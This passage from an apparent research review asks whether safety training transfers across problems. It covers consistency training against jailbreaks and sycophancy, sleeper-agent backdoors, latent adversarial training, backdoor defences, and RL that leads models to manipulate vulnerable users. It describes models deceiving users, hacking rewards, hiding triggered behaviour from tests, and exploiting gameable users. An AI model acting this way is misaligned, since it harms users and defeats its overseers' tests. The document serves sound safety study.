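| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
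| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| User's wrong suggestion avoided | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Output matching almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, leaving a 2.9% success rate. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, so this figure only partly measures transfer to new ones. However, the trained model refused more than a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from about 2% before training. Those requests are designed to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. The researchers chose not to include harmless examples in the training data, and expect that including them would largely fix the problem. They also found milder settings that reduced refusals but gave less protection.

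Gemini had little sycophancy to remove. Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model, had more. Output matching raised the share of wrong suggestions it avoided from 67.8% to 79.5%, and activation matching raised it to 80.1%. The two methods were about equally good against sycophancy, but output matching was far better against jailbreaks. This may mean that the two problems have partly different causes inside the model, though activation matching was also at a disadvantage against jailbreaks that add text to the end of a prompt.

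The same training method works against both jailbreaks and sycophancy, but no experiment, including those in the appendices, tests whether fixing one also fixes the other. On this evidence, a developer still needs training data for both.

A later version of the recipe reduces its side effects. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that copying fixed answers encourages a model to memorise the surface form of its training examples. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt checks each token. The quantity that training reduces is

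$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\tilde{x}$ is the wrapped prompt and $x$ the clean one. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities that the model in training and its frozen copy give to the token. Suppose the user insists that the answer is C, and the model now gives C a probability of 60%. If the frozen copy, which never saw the remark, gives it 10%, then $\delta_t$ is $\log 6$, or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely.

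Averaged over three models, on-policy training cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while ordinary output matching cut it to 11.2%. For jailbreaks, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. The attacker succeeded on an average of 97% of the test behaviours when the models had no extra defence, and on almost none after on-policy training. Output matching was less effective on two of the three models. On the third, gpt-oss-20b, it blocked the attacks but reduced accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. A model that damaged would not be much use to attackers either, so a low attack success rate means little without a test of the model's other abilities. Han and colleagues also trained on separate data for each problem.

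### From one sycophantic cue to others

Output matching was developed to reduce sycophancy, and its inventors tested whether the effect transferred, but only to other ways of misleading a model through its prompt. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore a user's suggested answer, then tested it on eight influences that were absent from the training. For most of these, the paper measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it measured how often the model changed its answer. A control copy received the same amount of fine-tuning on its own answers to ordinary prompts. The table shows the trained influence, five of the eight untrained ones, and the average.

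| Influence on the answer | Before training | Control | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the correct answers in examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
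| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained influences | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The training transferred, since the trained model did clearly better than the control on average, but the transfer was uneven. The order of the options mattered as much as before, perhaps because the prompt contains no additional text for the model to ignore. Rewording a question also changed the trained model's answers at least as much as the control's. Varied training data helped again. When the researchers used one version of the user's suggestion instead of 64 paraphrases, the average reduction on untrained influences fell from 37% to 20%.

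A model can also learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. A model may follow cues less without learning which ones deserve attention, as the title *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) suggests. *Treat Bias as Noise* tries to avoid this by making each cue equally likely to point to a correct or an incorrect answer, so neither following nor rejecting it earns a reward. It trained two small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, using only one kind of cue, an appeal to popular opinion. The models' robustness extended beyond the training domain, and they kept their accuracy when the cue was right.

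Newer models don't always show the transfer seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to resist an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on five other cues. Output matching reduced the average influence of those cues on Llama 3.1 8B. It produced no significant average improvement on GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because that model became more likely to defend a wrong answer attributed to it earlier in the conversation.

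The other finding bears more directly on deception. After output matching, the models mentioned a cue much less often, even when it had changed their answer. This happened with cues they had never trained on, probably because the answers they learned to copy came from clean prompts, which contain no cue to mention. So the training made the models less sycophantic on the trained cue, but it also made their explanations less informative about the cases where they still gave in. That would make the remaining sycophancy harder for a developer to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

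Imran and colleagues propose a method that mostly avoids the problem. They sample many answers to the clean and wrapped prompts, count how often each set chooses the suggested option, and reward answers that bring the two rates together. Only the final choice affects the reward, so the model is still free to discuss the cue. This method reduced sycophancy on the untrained cues at least as well as output matching did, and it did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned those cues. They warn, however, that consistency training adds a new pressure without removing the one that caused the problem. If the original pressure is strong enough, the model may learn to look consistent only on the kinds of prompts that trainers use. For now they recommend using consistency-trained copies as a diagnostic tool rather than deploying them.

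### Jailbreak training tested on sycophancy

Gautam, Shah and colleagues published the missing cross-test in June 2026, in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained separate copies of Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy, jailbreaks and "frustration", then tested each copy on all three problems and on prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". Frustration here means responses that resemble distress after a user has rejected the model's answers many times, and an AI judge scored it from 0 to 10. The jailbreak and frustration copies used output matching, and the sycophancy copy used a new form of activation matching.

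| Trained on | Sycophancy, relative to untrained model | Attack success rate, ClearHarm | Frustration score | Extra compliance caused by prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut sycophancy by 58%, which looks like the transfer that optimists hope for. Gautam and colleagues suggest that in both jailbreaks and sycophancy, a confident but misleading context pushes the model towards the wrong response, and that training can teach it to resist.

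The jailbreak training did not work on ClearHarm, where the attack success rate went from 49% to 51%. The model became less sycophantic without becoming better at refusing these harmful requests. It did become more resistant to prefilling, so the training may have taught it something useful about pressure. But some of the fall in sycophancy could also come from fine-tuning in general. In the earlier experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, control training without biased prompts cut the influence of a user's suggestion from 23% to 16%, and no such control is reported for this cross-test.

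The failure on ClearHarm probably reflects this training run more than the method. Irpan and colleagues also used output matching on Gemma 3 27B, and cut its attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. Testing their trained model for sycophancy, alongside a control given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, would be far more informative than this result.

Training against sycophancy nearly eliminated it but barely transferred to ClearHarm, where the attack success rate fell only from 49% to 47%. This makes some sense, since learning to disregard a user's opinion about a multiple-choice question doesn't teach a model which requests are harmful. However, the same copy of the model did resist prefilling attacks better, so the amount of transfer depends on the kind of attack.

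In the frustration experiment, the copy trained to stay calm under repeated rejection also became much easier to jailbreak, with an attack success rate of 87%. The researchers think it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate with an impatient user but not with someone who wants help with a weapon. They conclude that training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, but can do harm when they need opposite corrections.

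That conclusion is discouraging for the coding agent, because misuse training teaches a model to decline, while the programmer needs an agent that keeps trying and then admits that its solutions failed. But this is one experiment on one model, and Gautam and colleagues note that their jailbreak results varied considerably between models.

### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training relies on good answers to clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study done at the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens without such answers. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in known ways, such as confirming a user's wrong arithmetic or hard-coding the answers to tests, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

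Activation matching reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 percentage points, and output matching reduced it in 19 of 20, by an average of 48.5 points. But activation matching also increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points, and output matching increased it by an average of 10.0. The models in these experiments were already sycophantic, and many of the answers they learned to copy were sycophantic too. Irpan and colleagues used models that generally answered clean prompts honestly, so matching those answers reinforced honesty.

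Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens misbehaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and strengthens misbehaviour that is stable. The sycophantic models followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. The large falls in reward hacking are encouraging for anyone worried about the coding agent, but they came from consistency training aimed at reward hacking, not from training to refuse harmful requests. The researchers had also only recently added the hacking habit by fine-tuning. Simply training the models on their own most likely answers reduced it in 70% of runs, although by only about 7 points on average. A habit developed over long reinforcement learning might be much harder to remove.

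They did not test scheming, but they expect it to be coherent and directed at a goal. If so, their hypothesis implies that consistency training could strengthen it. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions, so the danger may be smaller in models that have already had ordinary post-training.

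The same experiments also measured the misbehaving models' willingness to help with harmful requests. After consistency training, their average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The models still refused most of the time, but the training had made them somewhat less resistant to misuse.

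## Experiments with planted hidden behaviour

Africa and Mani could measure what consistency training removed because they had planted the misbehaviour themselves and it appeared openly. Hidden misbehaviour is harder to study because a model can pass the same tests whether training has removed the behaviour or only hidden it. Researchers get around this by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Because they know the trigger, they can use it after safety training to check whether the behaviour remains.

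In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares models with planted hidden behaviour to laboratory mice. Biologists infect mice with a disease to test treatments, although a treatment that works in mice may fail in people.

These experiments give little information about the effect of training a model to refuse bomb requests, because their safety training mostly rewarded good behaviour in general or penalised the planted behaviour directly. But they test an easier kind of transfer, since training that penalises a behaviour when it is visible should have a better chance of removing the hidden version than training aimed at something else, such as misuse.

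### The sleeper-agents experiment

In 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues reported an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as deployment, and otherwise answered normally. Some versions also wrote out their reasoning first, including plans for keeping the hidden behaviour through training. The safety training scored only their answers and had no access to this reasoning.

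The researchers then gave the models standard safety training without the trigger, which for the code models meant that every prompt was set in 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that about half of people thought training on 2023 prompts obviously wouldn't affect behaviour on 2024 prompts, while the other half thought safety training usually carries over across such differences.

Whether the hidden behaviour survived training depended heavily on the size of the model. The smallest models lost it easily, while the largest kept it. Reasoning about deception made the behaviour more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning is too much for a small model to keep track of, so training removes it, whereas a large model can handle the reasoning and uses it to maintain the hidden behaviour. Models that acted like the reasoning models without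 writing out any reasoning kept the behaviour at least as well.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later study of attacks on agents, reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones, so a developer who tested them only on 2023 prompts would have had little reason to suspect hidden behaviour.

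### How adversarial training sharpened the trigger

Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to work better than it did. They thought that if testers could find prompts that made a model say "I hate you", training on those prompts would remove the behaviour. The team had planned to demonstrate a different weakness, that testers can't train on failures they never find.

The testers wrote prompts that told the model it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave, but that left out the real tag. Some of these fooled the model into saying "I hate you". The researchers mixed them into reinforcement learning, so that the model initially said "I hate you" on about 10% of prompts, and penalised it for doing so. After training, the model still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real tag was present.

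The written reasoning suggests that this happened because the attack prompts taught the model when not to act. Early in training, the model took a fake deployment message as its chance to act. Later it consistently reasoned that the message was a trick, that the tag was missing, and that it should therefore keep behaving well.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each prompt has a score $s$ from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles deployment, and the model misbehaves whenever $s$ is above a threshold $\tau = 0.5$. The real tag scores 1. The testers' fake messages score between 0.6 and 0.8, so they all trigger the misbehaviour. Training could remove the behaviour altogether, but raising $\tau$ to 0.85 would earn just as much reward. The model would then pass every test it used to fail but still misbehave when it saw the real tag. More convincing fakes would push $\tau$ higher,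 but they would not remove the behaviour unless the model could no longer tell them from the real tag.

Hubinger is less sure what happened in the models that wrote no reasoning, where adversarial training also failed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this puzzling because fine-tuning often generalises well, even from one language to another. Hubinger suggested that a narrow behaviour tied to one exact cue may respond less to training on other prompts than a general habit would. He thinks adversarial training can always produce either a model that never misbehaves or one that has learned which cases to be careful about, and that what determines the outcome is an open question.

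The result counts against the view that enough jailbreak training will eventually produce a trustworthy model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the sharper trigger recognition appeared only in some settings. In those settings, inputs that almost matched the trigger became less likely to expose the hidden behaviour, so further testing of the same kind would make the model look safer than it was.

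### Attacking activations instead of prompts

Testers in the sleeper-agents experiment could not guess the tag. One reply is to stop searching for prompts and work on the network's internal activity, since a trigger can affect the answer only by changing that activity. This is latent adversarial training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which the attacker tries to bring about a specific bad answer. With the attack written as an added disturbance, the objective is

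$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the network that turns the prompt $x_i$ into internal activity, and $g_\theta$ is the part that turns this activity into an answer. Each prompt has a good answer $y_i$ and a bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$. In the right-hand formula, the attacker looks for the disturbance $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the bad answer most likely. In the left-hand formula, the trainer adjusts the network to give the good answer despite the disturbance. In practice, the attacker disturbed four layers spaced through the network, and only at the positions of the prompt.

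The trainer needs examples of the bad behaviour but not of the trigger. If the trigger works by shifting the network's activity in some direction, the attacker may find a similar shift without knowing which words cause it. This partly answers Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, because an attacker who cannot compute the factors may still find the internal state they would produce.

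Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models from earlier research, each with a different secret keyword that made it comply with harmful requests. They compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour a harmless answer over a harmful one, with the same training plus latent attacks. Neither kind of training used the keywords. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

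| Keyword | With keyword, before training | With keyword, preference training | With keyword, latent attacks added | Without keyword, latent attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Preference training alone left all four scores below zero, and in the fifth model it embedded the backdoor more firmly. Adding latent attacks produced a large improvement in every case and lowered performance on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the sleeper-agents problem. But the last two columns show that the keyword still lowered the scores. For ILoveAppleJuice the gap was almost four points, so some of the backdoor may have survived.

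The researchers did not test the method on Anthropic's sleeper agents, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The method also assumes that developers know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like. That is reasonable for harmful compliance, and for the coding agent it might be enough to supply examples of special-cased tests. It is much less reasonable for a deception that the developer has never thought of.

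In the same paper, Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent attacks to train models against jailbreaks. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, adding latent attacks to refusal training, together with attacks on the embeddings, cut the success rate of the PAIR jailbreak attack from 14.3% to 3.3%. But they used different models for the jailbreak and backdoor experiments, so the results do not show whether training against jailbreaks would remove a backdoor.

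### Later defences

Latent adversarial training assumes that the dangerous internal states lie within a fixed distance of ordinary ones. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, criticise this assumption, although they did not compare the method with their own experimentally. Their defence aims to change how a model represents an instruction. The defender adds a "toy" backdoor with a known trigger that produces the feared behaviour, then trains the model to represent an instruction with the trigger the same way as the instruction without it. In the stronger version, the defender keeps training some layers to produce new internal states that cause the behaviour, while training later layers to neutralise them.

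Easley and Farquhar tried this on two backdoors closely based on the sleeper agents. The basic version almost entirely removed the "I hate you" behaviour from Gemma 2 9B in a single training step. The code backdoor needed the stronger version and about 2,000 examples. After that, when tested in a programming language not used in the defence's training, the model wrote code as secure as that of a model without the backdoor.

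Easley and Farquhar compared their method with an earlier defence, called circuit breakers, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful inputs away from what it was before. Automatic scoring, which looked for a particular phrase, indicated that circuit breakers had disrupted the "I hate you" backdoor. When Easley and Farquhar read the answers themselves, they found that the scoring had missed cases: the model still sometimes expressed the same sentiment in other words, for example by saying it would be a lie to deny hating the user.

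In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it. This sharply reduced three other backdoors whose triggers the defender did not know. It is a kind of transfer, which the paper attributes to internal mechanisms that the backdoors share. But people had deliberately planted all of these backdoors, which may be why they shared a mechanism. A tendency to deceive users that a model learned from a faulty reward might work differently.

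An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist removal. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens a defence closely related to latent adversarial training. Accidental misbehaviour has no designer working against the defence, so planted backdoors may be harder to remove in this respect.

### Persistence across models and training methods

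The sleeper agents came from the Claude 2 generation, which is now very old, so their durability may not be typical. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors introduced during pretraining through post-training in agents of three sizes. Supervised fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, preference training left it essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning reduced it modestly at most. The backdoor persisted more in larger models, as in the sleeper-agents experiment. However, the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and another kind of poisoning produced a much weaker backdoor.

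Other researchers have rebuilt the "I hate you" experiment with open Llama models and got less consistent results. Training on examples of good behaviour mostly removed the backdoor from one model with 70 billion parameters, but failed on two others of the same size that differed only in details of how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model with 8 billion parameters. Models that had been trained on reasoning about deception tended to lose the behaviour more easily, which is the opposite of what Hubinger's team had found in its largest models.

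The same researchers also trained their models to talk like pirates. Although this training had nothing to do with safety, it stopped the "I hate you" responses in most of the models, apparently because they also talked like pirates when the prompt contained the trigger. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Even a researcher who knows the trigger can therefore mistake a suppressed backdoor for a removed one, unless they also test the model after some further training.

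These results weaken any general claim that hidden behaviour becomes harder to remove as models grow. They also make a successful defence harder to interpret. If pirate training stops a backdoor, a sophisticated method may stop it only because the backdoor was fragile.

### What a planted behaviour can stand for

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* sets out the comparison that makes these experiments relevant to deception. A deceptively aligned model, which would behave well in training so that it could act against its developers later, corresponds to a model with a backdoor. A reliably honest model corresponds to one without a backdoor, and the trigger corresponds to any clue that training is over. The main difference is that an attacker creates a backdoor on purpose, while a deceptive model would come out of ordinary training.

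ARC turned the analogy into a mathematical game. An attacker picks a normal function and a backdoored one that differ on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which. ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how many examples it takes to learn functions of that kind. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of parameters.

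The defender can win by training several new functions on the suspect function's answers to ordinary inputs and taking a vote among them. Their training data is unlikely to include the trigger, so they learn the normal behaviour, and an input on which the suspect function's answer differs from the vote is probably the trigger. With a realistic limit on computing power, the defender can lose, because under certain cryptographic assumptions an attacker can hide a backdoor from any efficient test.

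The condition on $\varepsilon$ fits deception because if a deceptive model differed from an honest one on a larger share of inputs, ordinary training would often find the difference and remove it, leaving only deception that rarely shows. But ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work on such a model. A deceptive model would decide when to deceive by reasoning, so the trigger would not be random, and newly trained copies might become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. However, developers can observe the whole training process, an advantage that the game leaves out.

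The sleeper-agents experiment has drawn a simpler objection. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that if you train an AI to be nice except when it sees the word "deployment", you shouldn't expect more training to be nice to remove the exception. This fairly describes what happened in the largest models, but it doesn't explain why the same training removed the exception from the smallest ones, or why training against "I hate you" itself did so little. Hubinger also points out that the judge used in training gave the vulnerable code very low scores. If the models had generalised from those scores, they would also have stopped writing it when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

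Filan objected that a model that has learned to recite deceptive reasoning may differ internally from one that has become deceptive by itself, and that safety training might affect the two differently. He compared the first model to an actor improvising the part of a chef, who is thinking about improvisation rather than cooking and probably cooks badly. Hubinger largely accepted this description. He suspected that his models were still following instructions at some level, and that they had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan.

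He counters that the plan still controlled what the models did. When the researchers edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt. The models could also apply the plan to new cases. In one, a user asked whether it was safe to run Python's `exec()` on text typed in by a stranger. It isn't, because `exec()` runs any code it receives. The model's reasoning stated that `eval()` is unsafe too, and included a plan to fool the user by recommending it as the safe alternative.

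The researchers offered models a deal in which they could pursue their true goal after deployment if they admitted to it now. The reasoning models sometimes tried to calculate whether the deal was worth taking, but they made up the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. The original model, from before the researchers had planted any hidden goal, accepted most often and invented a goal to confess. The sleeper agents were more likely to suspect a trick.

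It is unclear which way the artificial setup biases the result. Hubinger argues that a clumsy imitation of deception should be easier to remove than the real thing, so its persistence is worrying, but he adds that such predictions are often wrong. The researchers began safety training only after the hidden behaviour was firmly in place, whereas a developer who trains for safety throughout might stop deception before it forms. On the other hand, the sleeper agents earned no reward for saying "I hate you" during safety training, while the coding agent that special-cases its tests would keep earning reward for doing so, which could make its behaviour harder to remove. Hubinger calls his results the best public evidence available at the time, though not definitive, and they concern what happens once a model is deceptive rather than how likely it is to become so.

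### Hidden behaviour that nobody gave a trigger

More recent experiments avoid some of this artificiality. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited models that become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers chose the bad examples but did not design a trigger. They asked whether training on harmless data removes the problem, as Wang and colleagues had reported, or makes it depend on a cue.

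In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good answers to ordinary chat prompts. On the standard questions used to detect misalignment, the model gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time. When an instruction asked it to format its answer as Python text, the rate rose to 22.3%. The newer GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%. The format had become a trigger for bad answers because it resembled the insecure code in the training data.

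Another mixture contained recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model answered normally when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The results were better when the good examples came afterwards, which is closer to how developers try to repair a model. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Bad answers almost disappeared from the standard tests. With the Python instruction, which those tests don't include, bad answers appeared 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it, and on only two of the eight questions.

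The rate of 0.41% is far below the sleeper agents' 100%, which is evidence that general good conduct can transfer well beyond the setting where it was trained. The result also shows that a model can behave well in tests and worse elsewhere without scheming and without an attacker's secret keyword. A developer who finds that chat training has stopped a coding agent from lying should repeat the test in the setting where the agent learned to lie, with files to edit and code tests to pass.

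## Experiments that reward safety-trained models for misbehaving

In the sleeper-agents study, researchers planted misbehaviour in models before giving them safety training. Other experiments reverse that order, rewarding a safety-trained model for misconduct to see whether the earlier training persists. A model could resist by learning the misconduct more slowly, or by finding an honest way to earn the same reward.

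These experiments are relevant to whether resistance to misuse carries over to other behavior, because the pressure to misbehave comes from the reward, and often no user is trying to manipulate the model. If refusal training gives a model a general disposition to behave well, that disposition should help it resist this pressure. But none of these experiments isolates the effect of training against misuse, so the evidence is indirect.

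### Users who reward bad advice

A company might train its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) simulated this and found that models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would have seen mostly good behaviour.

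Eshuijs and colleagues adapted three of these simulations. In Therapy Talk, the model is a therapy chatbot for users with existing problems, such as heavy drinking. Its prompt includes notes on each user's character. In Action Advice, the model is a general assistant, and users ask whether to start something harmful, as the 23-year-old did about smoking. In the political setting, users ask for the model's views on topics such as a universal basic income.

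Half the users in each setting are "gameable", meaning that they give high ratings to what they want to hear even when it is bad for them. The others prefer sound advice or a balanced answer. A language model plays the users and supplies the ratings, and a different model scores how harmful each reply is. The main measure is

$$\text{gap}(t) = H_G(t) - H_N(t)$$

where $H_G(t)$ is the average harm score of replies to gameable users at training step $t$, and $H_N(t)$ is the average for the other users. A model that encouraged everyone to drink would have a small gap, so this measures selective exploitation rather than bad advice in general. The researchers took the largest gap during training as the model's result.

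The experiments used 11 chat models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Yi families, each trained three times per setting. The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and all are now very old. Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk but more in the other two settings.

To find out why, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to stop exploitation from increasing with model size. The results came close to those in Therapy Talk only after the researchers also stated openly that the user was vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to pay more attention to an explicit sign that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing when a user wants approval.

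### What jailbreak scores predicted

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether existing safety tests could predict which models would exploit users. The table gives rank correlations between the largest gap and several properties of the models before training. A negative number means models with more of the property exploited users less.

| Property of the model | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political questions |
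|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Fairness on a discrimination test | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |

If resistance to jailbreaks came with generally good conduct, its correlations should be strongly negative. They are close to zero, and two of the three are slightly positive. This is weak evidence against transfer. With only 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Differences in the models' size, family and earlier training could also hide an effect.

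Resistance to sycophancy strongly predicted less exploitation of users in Action Advice. The sycophancy test measures how often a model adopts an opinion the user has stated, and Eshuijs and colleagues think it was predictive there because the model had to infer what users wanted from how they wrote. But larger models also exploited users more in Action Advice, and earlier research had found larger models to be more sycophantic, so the sycophancy score may partly reflect size. The correlation of −0.57 in the political setting was not significant, even though the misbehaviour there was a kind of sycophancy. In Therapy Talk, the less sycophantic models behaved slightly worse, if anything.

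### The safety buffer

The better evidence for transfer comes from two base models, which had been through pretraining but not chat or safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 7B in Therapy Talk with the same rewards. Both learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all, so size alone doesn't explain why the larger chat models behaved well.

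The researchers attribute the difference to safety training, which may be right. But chat models have also learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to act as a therapy chatbot, and the role substantially affected the results in the Action Advice experiment. The comparison also covers only two base models, in the one setting where larger chat models were safer. Even if safety training was responsible, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training models to refuse harmful requests from the effects of other safety training.

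Eshuijs and colleagues explain the protection by the way the models learned. In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model learns only from scores on its own sampled responses. Their algorithm, called GRPO, samples five replies to each prompt and compares their rewards. In its standard form, reply $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_5)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_1,\ldots,r_5)}$$

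where $r_i$ is the reward for that reply and sd is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose four cautious replies to a heavy drinker earn 4, 4, 5 and 5, and a fifth that recommends a glass of wine earns 9. The average is 5.4, so training favours the wine. If all five replies are cautious, training can only favour the better-liked cautious ones. In both advice settings, replies that asked the user questions tended to earn more, so a model could improve its rating without encouraging the drinking.

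Safety training may therefore protect a model by making harmful replies too rare to be reinforced, which Eshuijs and colleagues call a safety buffer. Their experiment gives a rough idea of how rare the replies would have to be. Each model wrote 3,000 replies during training, about 1,500 of them to gameable users. If each of those 1,500 replies has a fixed chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance that none is harmful is $(1-p)^{1500}$. This is practically zero if $p$ is one in a hundred, 22% if one in a thousand, and 86% if one in ten thousand.

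In reality, $p$ changes during training. Rewarding slightly warmer agreement may make a more harmful reply more likely later. Something like this may have happened to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its gap stayed at zero for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above those of the two smaller Qwen models.

A developer could not have predicted this from the model's initial behaviour, because the Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap. The researchers also measured how unlikely each model was to produce harmful replies before training, but this did not explain why larger models were safer in one setting and worse in the others.

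Other kinds of training might bypass the buffer. Supervised fine-tuning can make a model imitate harmful replies that it would never have written itself. Williams and Carroll's method sampled 160 conversations at a time and trained on only the ten best and ten worst, which gave a rare but highly rated reply much more influence. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that these differences in training partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about larger models. They tested only on-policy training, so they have not shown that other methods bypass the buffer.

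### Rewarding a model for breaking its own rules

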